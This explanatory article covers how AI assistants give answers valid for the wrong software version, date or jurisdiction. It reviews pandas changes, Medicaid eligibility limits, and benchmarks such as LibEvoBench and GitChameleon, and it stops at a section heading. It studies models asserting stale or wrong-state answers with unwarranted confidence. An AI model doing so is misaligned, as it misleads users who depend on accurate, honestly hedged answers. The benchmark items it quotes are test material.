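# How AI assistants confuse software versions, dates and jurisdictions, and how they should hedge

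## How a correct answer can depend on version, date or place

Many factual questions have several correct answers, each valid only for a particular software version, period or jurisdiction. The right way to call a function depends on which release of a library the programmer has installed, and the income limit for a public benefit depends on the state and the year. An answer's *validity condition* is the version, date or jurisdiction for which it is correct. AI assistants (chat and coding programs built on large language models) often give an answer that is correct under a different condition from the user's. They state it as confidently as one that fits the user's case, sometimes even after the user has said which condition applies.

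Unlike an invented answer, an answer for the wrong version, date or place has worked for somebody, so an old web page or a colleague's memory may well confirm it.

### Adding a row in pandas

pandas is a Python library for working with tables of data, which it calls DataFrames. For years, programmers could add a row with the `append` method:

```
df = df.append({"city": "Oslo", "sales": 12}, ignore_index=True)
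```

In January 2022 the library's developers deprecated the method. It still ran, but it now printed a warning that a later version would drop it, and the release notes, pandas' *What’s new in 1.4.0* (2022), recommended the function `concat` instead. The documentation for version 1.5 from pandas still describes `append`, under a deprecation notice. The removal came on 3 April 2023, in the release that pandas' *What’s new in 2.0.0* (2023) documents. Since then the line above has stopped with an AttributeError, common enough that Built In's *How to Fix AttributeError* is a tutorial on that one message. The replacement is clumsier but runs on 1.5 and 2.0 alike:

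```
df = pd.concat([df, pd.DataFrame([{"city": "Oslo", "sales": 12}])], ignore_index=True)
```

The timing followed a policy published in pandas' *What's new in 1.0.0* (2020), which introduces deprecations in minor releases and enforces them in major ones. When a user writes "I'm on 2.0", an informed reader can therefore infer that whatever carried a deprecation warning in the 1.x series is probably gone.

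Suppose that user asks how to add a row. The possible replies look like this:

| The user has | The reply | What happens | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| pandas 2.0 | `concat`, because `append` is gone | It runs | Correct |
| "the current pandas" | `append` | Error; the answer was right until April 2023 | Stale |
| pandas 2.0 | `append` | Error; the answer is right for 1.5 | Anachronistic |
| pandas 2.0 | `df.add_row(...)` | Error; pandas has no such method | Invented |
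| pandas 2.0 | `concat`, whatever the version | It runs | Correct by luck |
| pandas 2.0 | `concat`, with a note that 2.0 removed `append` | It runs, and the user can check the reason | Correct, with the version named |

A stale answer was once correct for the case in question but no longer is. An anachronistic answer fits an earlier or later version or period than the one the user named. pandas' *What's new in 3.1.0* (October 2026) introduces the method `DataFrame.select`, so an assistant that suggested it to someone using pandas 1.5 would be wrong because the method is too new for that version. For the same user, `append` would be correct, but `concat` is better advice because it will still work after an upgrade.

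A reply that only recommends `concat` doesn't show whether the assistant knew the answer or was lucky. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models know successive versions of Python libraries, describes a related problem. Models that miss the right call tend to fall back on common ones that are valid in most versions, which hides their lack of version knowledge. A tester can distinguish knowledge from luck by asking a question that has different correct answers for the two versions, such as "Does `append` work on my version?"

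### The same problem with a benefit limit

Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, covers pregnant women up to an income limit that each state sets as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Alaska's limit was 200% in July 2024 and 225% in July 2025, according to MACPAC's *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Levels* (2024, 2026), tables from the commission that advises Congress on the programme. An assistant that answers "200%" for Alaska in July 2025 may be giving the state's old limit, a stale answer. It could equally be giving the limit for Nevada or Ohio, which was 200% in July 2025. That error would be a *wrong-jurisdiction substitution*, a real rule of one place given for another. An answer of "230%" would not be clearly wrong, because KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Income Eligibility Limits for Pregnant Women*, from a health-policy research organisation, lists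 that figure for Alaska. KFF's figure includes five percentage points of income that the rules disregard.

This is why *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) defines correctness as a relation between an answer and a context. A rule sets a value G(q, j, t, d) for a quantity q in jurisdiction j at time t under legal definition d. An answer A to a question about that context is correct when A = G(q, j, t, d), so the same answer can be correct in one context and wrong in another. In the pandas case, the version number replaces the jurisdiction and the date.

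Iowa's limit fell from 375% to 215% of the poverty line between the two tables. Iowa Public Radio (2025) put the new cutoff for a family of four at $67,080, down from $117,000. Those figures are based on the 2024 poverty line. On the 2025 line in MACPAC's notes, 215% comes to about $69,100. The start date is also unclear. The statute, Iowa Legislature's *Senate File 2251*, attaches the 215% limit to extended postpartum coverage beginning on 1 January 2025, while the state's health department, Iowa HHS, gives 1 April for the change. A careful answer about February 2025 would have to mention this discrepancy.

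### Terms

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can produce from its weights, the numbers set during training, without documents or tools. It still matters for coding agents that could look things up because, as Cipollone and colleagues point out, an agent writes hundreds of calls per file in one pass and consults documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge. Calling `append` on pandas 2.0 raises an error, which an agent will notice if it runs its own code. Other changes alter the result without raising an error. Given the two dates 13-01-2000 and 12-01-2000, older versions of pandas read the second as 1 December, while version 2.0 reads it as 12 January.

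The *training cutoff* is the date on which a model's training data ends, according to its developer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model may not be aware of later events. A model can also know less about the period just before that date, so Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff". Both dates are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025 and a training cutoff of July 2025. The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which a model actually knows facts, as measured by researchers.

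A model's training cutoff explains fewer version errors than users tend to assume. Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for the current Claude models, so they cannot have learned from training what pandas released in October. But they could have learned about the removal of `append`, which had been public for three years by June. Cipollone and colleagues attribute the problem to training that mixes code and documentation from many versions into one set of weights, with no explicit mechanism for keeping them apart.

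*Retrieval* means fetching documents when a question is asked and adding them to the prompt. It can supply facts newer than the model's training cutoff, but whether a fetched page is correct also depends on version, date or place. For example, the code examples on the pandas 1.5 manual page for `append` fail on pandas 2.0. Researchers call it a *context-memory conflict* when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

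The *provenance* of a piece of knowledge is its source, its date, and the version or place it describes. A retrieved page usually has this information in its heading, but a sentence generated from a model's weights does not come with it. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) therefore proposes that an assistant should be able to express doubt and show where a claim came from.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular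 line of code.

*Abstention* is declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the rate down to 5%. A *hedge* loses less information because it keeps the answer and states what is uncertain or which condition it assumes, as in "`append` works before 2.0, so check your version first."

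### Four faults

Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can state the fact from its weights when asked in some reasonable wording. The same wrong `append` answer can therefore come from quite different failures, which need different fixes.

The model may lack the information that pandas removed the method. If so, no wording can supply it, and only new training data or retrieval will help.

An assistant may know the correct fact and still give the wrong answer. For example, it may correctly say that pandas 2.0 removed `append` when asked directly, but still use `append` when asked to write code. Training on more documents might not help much here, since the assistant already has the information but follows a more familiar pattern instead.

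A model may ignore the stated condition and give the same reply whether the prompt mentions 1.5, 2.0 or no version. That reply is the model's *default answer*, the one it gives when the user states no condition. This failure is easy to confuse with bad selection, in which the model reacts to the version number but still chooses the wrong answer, for instance because it places the removal in 3.0. Cipollone and colleagues saw something similar to bad selection when they found that adding a version line to the prompt changed the models' predictions without making them more accurate.

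The model may also fail to signal doubt. This can happen alongside any of the other faults or with a correct answer, as when the model guesses `concat` and the code happens to run.

### Doubt and honesty

Nobody designed the `append` reply to deceive. *Truthful AI* (2021), a conceptual study of standards for what AI systems assert, reserves the word "lie" for falsehoods that some process has strategically selected for the speaker's benefit. It also defines a less serious category, the negligent falsehood, as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such, whatever the reason for making it. Wording matters too, because even a claim that is more likely true than false can be unacceptable if it is expressed with far more confidence than it deserves.

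Whether this is a failure of *honesty* depends on the definition. *Truthful AI* calls a system honest if it avoids asserting what it does not believe, so a careless system can still be honest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) uses a broader definition from the philosophy of epistemic virtue, in which an honest speaker asserts, qualifies or withholds a claim in proportion to the justification for it. By that definition, a model can often be correct and still be epistemically dishonest. Yona and colleagues ask that an answer's wording match the model's internal uncertainty, and they call the remaining errors, where the model is confident and wrong, "honest mistakes".

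These accounts judge the `append` answer differently. If the model would give that answer every time, Yona and colleagues would class it as an honest mistake, but under *Truthful AI* it could still be negligent, given how long the release notes have been public. If the model answers `append` half the time and `concat` the other half, an unqualified "use `append`" is hard to defend under any of the three accounts. The wider notion fits this subject best, because the user cannot see that the model's answers vary and can judge its confidence only from its tone. An unqualified instruction implies that the speaker has grounds for it, whether or not anything in the system intended that.

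A reply that repeats the user's version number can mislead more than one that does not. In pandas 2.0, the advice "use `df.append()`" and the advice "in pandas 2.0, use `df.append()`" both fail with an AttributeError. The second also falsely implies that the answer is drawn from 2.0, which removes the user's best reason to check it. When the error appears, someone who got the first reply may suspect a version mismatch, while someone who got the second is more likely to suspect their own installation. The model can copy "2.0" from the question without knowing anything about that release. A version number is useful in a reply when it comes with something the user can check, such as the release in which the behaviour changed.

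### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled tests change one element of the prompt and hold the rest fixed. Swapping version 1.5 for 2.0 shows whether the stated version affects the reply, and adding the release note shows whether the model can use the fact when given it. Replies alone are poor evidence of where a wrong answer came from. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) proves this for cases like Alaska's 200%, where two sources set the same value. Any method that sees only the question, the answer and the reference records must return the same verdict whichever source the model used, so a method that names one source is wrong in one of the two cases. A statistical link between wrong answers and a state's own records can still show up across many answers. For a single answer, Feng treats a match with another state's value as consistent with substitution, but not as proof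 of it.

Researchers can read or alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Reading them can show that the right fact, or the stated version, is present in the network even though the answer is wrong, which suggests that missing knowledge is not the cause. If altering an activation changes the answer, that is evidence about the cause. But the model may not use a signal that researchers can read, and Yona and colleagues note that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly to new material.

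The most direct evidence about when models are uncertain but don't say so comes from measurements of self-knowledge. These compare a model's stated confidence, or the agreement among its repeated answers, with how often it is right, to establish whether the model was uncertain in the first place.

Training experiments can show whether a model answers wrongly because it lacks the right fact or because it selects the wrong one. If training that contains no new facts about the pandas library corrects the model's answers about it, the facts must already have been in the weights. This result holds for the model and training recipe tested, but may not hold for a commercial assistant.

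Observing everyday use shows how often such errors reach people and what harm they do, but it rarely identifies the cause. A log that contains `append` seldom records which version the user had installed, and it never records how the model would have answered a differently worded question.

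## Tests with software versions

Software suits controlled tests because developers publish every release of a library, and testers can still install most of the old ones. Testers can look up the right answer for any version or run the code to check it.

Early studies mostly counted outdated calls. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites one in which 37.4% of the library calls that GPT-3.5 wrote were deprecated. Such counts show a preference for old code, but not whether the code was wrong for the user's version. In 2024, two benchmarks specified the version in the question. VersiCode, by Wu and colleagues, mainly compared the model's text with a reference answer. *LibEvolutionEval* (2024) had models complete code for a particular version of a library. Cipollone and colleagues object that this test consists mostly of functions that never changed, for which the version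 makes no difference.

### How LibEvoBench works

LibEvoBench, which Cipollone and colleagues published in June 2026, covers ten versions of PyTorch (a deep-learning library), ten of NumPy (numerical arrays) and nine of SciPy (scientific computing). To find the versions that programmers use, they read about 70,000 dependency files from GitHub projects. Many projects used versions well behind the latest release.

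They combined the official documentation index with an inspection of the installed library to list the functions in each version, counting classes and methods as functions. A function's signature is its list of parameters and their default values. A function is *stable* if it has the same signature in every version covered, and *evolving* if some release added it, removed it or changed its signature. Between 33% and 71% of the functions are evolving, depending on the library.

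The benchmark has about 124,000 items, divided into three tasks:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in real code, taken from a project that depends on a known version.
- **API identification.** The model gets a version, a module and a description, and supplies the function's name. For SciPy 1.7, `scipy.fft.___` and a description of the inverse fast Hankel transform, the answer is `ifht`.
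- **Signature recall.** The model gets a function's name and a version, and writes out the full signature from memory.

The calling task comes with four kinds of prompt. L0 contains only the surrounding code, and L1 adds a description of the missing function with its name removed. L2 adds the version, so that a prompt looks roughly like this:

```
# requires: torch==2.2
# Documentation
# (what the missing function does)
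...
model = torch.____
```

In these three prompts the model must produce the function name that the original programmer used. L3 supplies the name and the version, and the score depends on the parameters.

Cipollone and colleagues sort wrong answers by looking them up in their record of all versions. A wrong function name is *invalid* if the function exists in the target version but isn't the one the programmer called. It is *anachronistic* if it exists only in other versions, and *unknown* if it exists in no version. Wrong parameters are either anachronistic or unknown.

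A single score, the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS), combines the results. S and E are a model's scores on stable and evolving functions for one version, and A is its rate of anachronistic errors on evolving functions:

```
B    = 2 × S × E / (S + E)
SEUS = average of [ mean(B) − 0.5 × sd(E) − 0.5 × A ]
```

The mean and standard deviation (sd) run over versions, and the outer average runs over libraries and tasks. B is a harmonic mean, so it stays low if the score on either evolving or stable functions is low. The second term penalises a model whose accuracy varies from version to version. GPT-5.4 has scores of 92.0 and 86.4, which give a B of about 89.1, and penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 lower the result to about 86.

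| Model | Stable | Evolving | Stability penalty | Anachronism penalty | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 67.9 |

The anachronism penalty differs by less than a point between the best and worst of the thirteen models. Setting both penalties to zero or doubling them barely changes the ranking. SEUS therefore mostly measures a model's knowledge of these libraries, and only slightly how often it mixes up their versions.

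### Does stating the version help?

The description in L1 raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points over the code alone. Cipollone and colleagues summarise this as a benefit of relevant documentation, which could mislead because they had removed the function's name and all version references from the descriptions. The remaining text described what the missing function does, not which release has it. Experiments that supply version-specific documents are a better test of documentation as a remedy.

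Adding the version in L2 brought no further gain, which is the main basis for the claim that models are "version-oblivious". The overall average is weak evidence for this claim because stable functions outnumber evolving ones by about five to one in the calling task, and the right answer for a stable function is the same in every version. A real gain on evolving functions might therefore not show up in the average.

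The separate scores for evolving functions rule this out. They hardly move either:

| Model | PyTorch, no version | PyTorch, version stated | NumPy, no version | NumPy, version stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.2% | 76.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
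| Qwen3.5 397B | 63.7% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 69.4% |

Across 34 combinations of model and library, the change ranges from −3.1 to +2.1 points and averages about +0.4. Each individual score has a margin of error of between 2 and 5 points.

So adding the version line to the prompt did not improve the answers, but it had little to correct. A function counts as evolving even if only its parameters changed, and in that case its name is right in every version that has it. Models also rarely picked a name that the target version lacks. With the version in the prompt, such names made up about 1% of answers or less for nearly every model.

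Models mix up versions more often when they have to recall parameters. But every LibEvoBench prompt that asks for parameters also states the version, so the results can't show whether stating it helps. "Version-oblivious" is a fair description of how these models choose function names, but the benchmark can't establish whether it also describes how they recall parameters.

Cipollone and colleagues say that falling back on common functions hides what models don't know. This habit could help explain the low rate of anachronistic names, but it suggests missing knowledge more than confusion between versions. Models also often invent names. When GPT-5 had to identify PyTorch functions, 38.5% of its answers were names found in no tracked version, and only 8.0% were real functions that didn't fit. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 6.7% and 8.0%. The numbers fit the paper's appendix, which calls version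 confusion a secondary failure, better than its conclusion, which blames "temporal confusion rather than fabrication".

### Parameters from the wrong version

Models mix up versions most clearly in the signature recall task. In one item, the model must give the signature of `LinearReLU`, a neural-network component, in PyTorch 2.3. It has to list every parameter, including any that are missing from other releases.

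On functions whose signatures had changed, generally 6 to 14% of the parameters a model listed were anachronistic. The strongest models did somewhat better, with GPT-5.5 at 6.3% on PyTorch, 4.0% on NumPy and 4.5% on SciPy. Unknown parameters were more common, at up to 42% for the weakest model, though some may work in practice because a Python function can accept named arguments that its signature doesn't list.

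The same mistake was much rarer in actual code. When models completed a real call at L3, 0.6 to 2.6% of the parameters they wrote were anachronistic. A call usually needs just a few of a function's parameters, and Cipollone and colleagues suggest that models leave out the ones they predict with less confidence. This lower rate is probably closer to what a programmer would see, but a single wrong parameter can stop a program, and a program contains many calls.

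### Newer releases are harder

GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored about 5 to 10 points lower on evolving functions than on stable ones. Much of that gap comes from recall. In PyTorch code completion at L1, GPT-5.5 scored 90.4% on stable functions and 89.0% on evolving ones. In SciPy signature recall, it scored 99.0% on stable functions and 80.1% on evolving ones.

The gap is narrow for old releases and wider for recent ones. Training cutoffs can't be the only cause, because the gap also widens for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every version in the benchmark. In models whose cutoffs fall within the period the benchmark covers, accuracy on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff, then by another 8.3 points beyond it. Accuracy on stable functions from the same releases stayed flat.

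Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version at the time of training. A function released a few months before the cutoff appears in little public code, so a model has few examples to learn from. Larger models have the same problem. Alibaba's three Qwen3.5 models share their training data, and the larger ones scored higher overall, but their scores fell at almost the same rate from one software release to the next.

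All the main results come from models that answered at once, without reasoning first. The researchers repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning switched on for three models. Scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still grew from the oldest release to the newest:

| Model | Gap without reasoning, oldest to newest | Gap with reasoning, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 points | 5.2 to 21.7 points |
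| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 points | 5.5 to 17.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 points | 4.7 to 10.9 points |

When the models used reasoning, stating the version slightly raised accuracy on evolving functions for all three, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. Without reasoning, the change ranged from −0.1 to 1.6 points.

The researchers also offered Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool on all 16,444 PyTorch calling items, and the model never used it. The instructions may partly explain this, since they told the model to output only the missing code. An agent with looser instructions might search more.

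GPT-5.5, the newest model in the benchmark, dates from April 2026, so current models may well do better. Progress across OpenAI's models has been uneven. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all scored between 71 and 72 on evolving functions before GPT-5.4 reached 86.4.

### GitChameleon 2.0

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) tests code by running it, since a match between function names doesn't prove that code works. The researchers spent about 350 hours writing 328 Python problems, each built around a documented change in one of 26 libraries. Every problem names an exact version, and the answer runs in an environment with that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, mostly from 2021 to 2023, so most of the models could have seen them in training.

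In one problem, the user has PyTorch 1.9.0 and wants the logarithm of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Misra and colleagues point out that PyTorch added a function for this, `torch.special.log_ndtr`, only in version 1.11. The correct solution for 1.9.0 uses SciPy. Another problem asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o-mini set the bandwidth with the old parameter `bw` instead of this version's `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

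Each problem has one visible test, which researchers can use to give a model feedback, and a larger set of hidden tests that determine the score. On a single attempt, most of the large commercial models passed the hidden tests on about half of the problems: 48.5% for GPT-4.1, 48.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.2% for OpenAI's o1. Gemini 3 Flash, added later, reached 55.2%. Most of these models are considerably older than the ones in LibEvoBench. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised o3-mini's score from 44.5% to 50.9% but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2%.

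Misra and colleagues also recorded how often a solution called all the functions in their reference answer, much as a name-matching test would. The two measures often gave different results. GPT-4.5 called all the reference functions in 52.8% of its solutions but passed the hidden tests in only 40.8%, so at least 12% of its solutions had the right functions and still failed. After feedback from the visible tests, GPT-4.1 passed on 63.4% of problems but called all the reference functions in only 48.3% of its solutions. At least 15% of its solutions therefore worked without calling all the reference functions, and a name-matching test would have marked them wrong.

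When generated code fails a test, the cause may be the wrong version or an ordinary bug. The benchmark has no functions that stayed the same across versions for comparison, and no matching prompts that leave out the version. The 48 to 51% baseline therefore can't be converted into a rate of version errors.

Some evidence suggests that GitChameleon measures more than general coding skill. Across a dozen models, scores correlated only weakly with those on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test (r = 0.13), and moderately with those on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports (r = 0.68). Models did best when a function's behaviour had changed, with success rates of 55 to 65%, and worst when the problem required a newly added feature, at 25 to 50%. Models also have trouble with recently added functions in LibEvoBench. However, success rates on GitChameleon hardly varied with release year between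 2021 and 2023, perhaps because all of these versions were already fairly old when developers trained the models.

### Error messages, documents and search

When a model failed a problem, Misra and colleagues could give it the error from the visible test and let it try again. In a separate experiment, they retrieved three documents for each problem from a collection of 536 and added them to the prompt. Success on the hidden tests changed as follows:

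| Model | Single attempt | With error feedback | With retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 68.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 67.7% | 37.8% |

Error feedback helped every model in the table, and it helped the smallest one most. In some cases, the model apparently could already write the right code and needed only a warning. For example, GPT-4.5 first passed a whole batch of matrices to a SciPy 1.8.1 function that accepts only one at a time. After receiving an error message that the function required a square matrix, it corrected the code without further help.

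In other cases the error message may contain the fix. The one in the seaborn example includes an instruction to use `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so the model can repair the code without knowing version 0.13.0. This might explain why GPT-4.1-nano, by far the weakest of the three GPT-4.1 models on a single attempt, did slightly better than the full-size model after feedback.

A second attempt can also help by itself. In *GhostAPI-V* (2026), a test of repairs after changes to internal APIs, 37.5% of the initial repairs passed the hidden tests. A retry alone raised this to 52.1%, and test feedback raised it to 58.3%. If GitChameleon is similar, a good part of its feedback gain comes from trying again. In *GhostAPI-V*, adding a full set of audited diagnostics to the test results made a larger difference, raising the pass rate to 77.1%. Adding the raw record of changes instead raised it only to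 62.5%.

Retrieval helped the larger models by roughly 7 to 10 points, and Claude 4 Sonnet did best with documents, solving 59.4% of problems. It may not have had the right page for some of the problems it failed, because the search system found only about half of the relevant documents. More than half of what the system returned was irrelevant, partly because most problems have fewer than three relevant documents.

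Agents that could search the web did no better than a single attempt unless they could also run code. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of problems with no tools, 23.9% with DuckDuckGo search, and 33.2% with search and a sandbox for running code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 41.7% to 55.3% when it got the sandbox. Gemini 1.5 Pro with Perplexity search was the exception, dropping from 46.5% to 44.4%.

Commercial coding assistants had access to the internet and a terminal. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 48.8%, the same as the model alone. Goose, running GPT-4.1, scored 55.5%.

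The coding assistant Zencoder had to compute a Bessel function with PyTorch 1.10, which provides it as `torch.special.i0`. Zencoder identified the right function at the start, but three searches failed to confirm that this version had it. It then wrote its own approximation, which was too inaccurate for large inputs and failed the tests. A one-line check of the installed library would have shown that the function was available.

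### Wrong code that runs

Some version changes, like the one in how pandas reads dates, can alter results without raising an error, so the model has no error to learn from. Whether a test catches such a change depends on its inputs.

In GitChameleon, GPT-4.1 passed the visible test on 76.8% of problems after error feedback, but the hidden tests on only 63.4%. So at least 13% of its solutions passed the one test the model had been shown but were wrong. For every model, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew after feedback. An AI coding agent wrote the hidden tests, with some manual correction. They exercise 96.5% of the code but may not include the inputs on which two versions differ.

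In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such silent changes using 73 tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js (a system for running JavaScript) and the database program SQLite. One task concerns Python's `sum()`, which became more accurate in a later version. The program still runs, but its results no longer match the totals already stored in a ledger.

They first listed every repair that could be built from a fixed set of code fragments, then calculated how many of the wrong ones would pass a check. When the check used only typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the release note describing the change, cut this to 6.5%. These rates cover all possible repairs in the set, including many that a model would never choose.

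In another experiment, models wrote whole programs. Among the wrong programs that ran cleanly on a typical input, the basic check passed 51.7% of those from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Adding the extra input reduced this to 11.4%. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote few wrong programs, but they were harder to catch. The basic check passed 71.3% of them, and 48.1% still passed with the extra input.

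## Tests with laws and benefit rules that differ by place

An answer that gives the wrong state's income limit doesn't trigger an error message the way outdated code can, so a tester has to compare it with official records. The result can vary severalfold depending on how many records the tester checks.

### Three Medicaid limits in 51 jurisdictions

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng asked two models "As of July 2025, what is [quantity] in [state]?", changing only the quantity and the state. The 153 questions covered the Medicaid income limits for pregnancy, infants and parents, as percentages of the federal poverty line, in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. Each question defined its limit exactly, including whether to add the five-point disregard. Feng took the correct values from MACPAC's tables and checked 102 of them against KFF's figures, of which 101 agreed.

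Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question twice from memory, without tools or prior reasoning. Feng pre-registered the study, which means fixing the prompt, the correct values and the error classes before collecting the data. Each wrong answer went into the first class that fitted:

1. the right limit, with the disregard handled the other way
2. a value from the same state's tables for 2018 to 2024
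3. a federal reference value (100%, 133% or 138%)
4. another state's current value
5. a number that matched none of these

This order makes the count of wrong-state answers conservative, because an answer falls into the fourth class only if the state's own values can't explain it. Feng called an error reproducible when both answers gave the same number.

| Model | Limit | Accuracy | State's own old value | Another state's value | No match | Two answers differed |
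|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Pregnancy | 59% | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Infants | 48% | 4 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Parents | 21% | 12 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pregnancy | 57% | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Infants | 68% | 1 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Parents | 28% | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The accuracy column covers all responses, and the other columns count items out of 51. GPT reproducibly gave another state's value on 25 of the 153 items, and Claude did so on 10. These made up 40% of GPT's reproducible errors and 20% of Claude's. The gap between the models is less certain than it looks because Claude's two answers agreed on only 77% of items, compared with 93% for GPT, so fewer of Claude's errors could count as reproducible. Counting every item where at least one of the two answers gave another state's value, the totals are 34 for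 GPT and 27 for Claude, a difference that chance could explain.

The Medicaid income limits for parents produced the most outdated answers. Some states set this limit in dollars, according to the notes to KFF's *Medicaid Income Eligibility Limits for Adults*. The poverty line rises every year, so a fixed dollar limit becomes a smaller percentage of it. In July 2024 the limit was 44% of the poverty line in Iowa and 15% in Indiana, according to MACPAC's *Medicaid Income Eligibility Levels as a Percentage of the Federal Poverty Level* (2024). A year later the limits were 41% and 14%, according to the 2026 edition of the same table.

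### Another state's value, or the state's own old one?

Claude gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents. That was Oklahoma's limit in 2018, and also in 2022 if one handles the disregard the other way, but in July 2025 it was Iowa's limit and no longer Oklahoma's. A tester who had only the current limits would conclude that Claude had mixed up the two states, when it may have given an old Oklahoma limit. The match with Iowa also depends on the year of the test, since Iowa's limit was 44% a year earlier.

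Claude's answer of 16% for parents in Indiana has the same problem. It matches both the Texas limit with the disregard added and Indiana's own limit in 2022. Indiana's limit then fell to 15% and 14%, so the answer seems more likely to be an old Indiana value.

Claude answered 218% for another Indiana limit. Indiana had no such value in any table from 2018 to 2025, so the answer was not an out-of-date Indiana figure from those years. Feng did not check earlier tables. Kentucky's limit is 218%, and so is New York's without the disregard. Feng counts the answer as a substitution, though nobody can tell which of the two states it came from.

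The number of apparent substitutions falls as the tester checks more of the asked state's own records:

| What the tester checks before blaming another state | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 37 | 47 |
| Also the other disregard convention and three earlier tables | 16 | 32 |
| Also every table from 2018 to 2024 (the main count) | 10 | 25 |
| Also every other number in the state's rows | 8 | 15 |

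The loosest check therefore finds three to five times as many substitutions as the strictest. The strictest check may remove too many, because a state's rows list limits for several groups and a wrong answer can match one of them by chance.

Feng's follow-up, *GT-FENG*, estimates how much of this drop is due to chance. Feng tested nine models on the same questions, then randomly shuffled each model's answers among the states, which breaks any real link between an answer and the state in the question. As Feng added records, the share of wrong answers that matched only other states fell from 58.6% to 33.1%. About 15 points of that 25-point drop also appeared with the shuffled answers. The remaining 10 points reflect a real link between the answers and the records of the state in the question, mostly in Claude, GPT, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Of Claude's wrong answers, 77.4% matched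 some record of the state in question, compared with 19.0% after shuffling.

Feng also tested the scoring method on answers whose source was known. He put a state's own 2018 limit into prompts for seven open-weight models and kept the answers that repeated it. When the reference records contained only other states' current limits, the method mislabelled half of these answers as wrong-state errors. After Feng added the states' full histories, it labelled 49.4% of the answers as purely outdated and the rest as ambiguous.

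None of this shows that the models invented their numbers. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so even a made-up number will often match one of them. To correct for this, Feng replaced each wrong answer with slightly higher and lower numbers and counted how often those matched:

```
FENG value = (O − N) / (W − N)
```

W is the number of wrong answers, O the number that match only other states, and N the number of matches expected from nearby values. A result of 0 means the wrong answers match no more often than nearby values do, and 1 means they all match. GPT had 68 wrong answers, including those that mishandled the disregard, and 47 matched only other states under the loosest check. Its FENG value was 0.50, which implies that nearby values would have matched about 26 times. Eight of the nine models had clearly positive values, so their wrong answers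 tend to be real limits from other states. But a model that repeats one real value for every state would also score high, so the measure can't distinguish confusing two states from giving a default answer.

Of the studies discussed here, only the Medicaid study can separate substitution from invention, and it does so better for groups of answers than for single answers. It covers models working from memory. Assistants that search for the rules may make different mistakes, and Public Benefits Bench, a test of advice on food assistance, examines some of those mistakes.

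### Matching conclusions to legal systems

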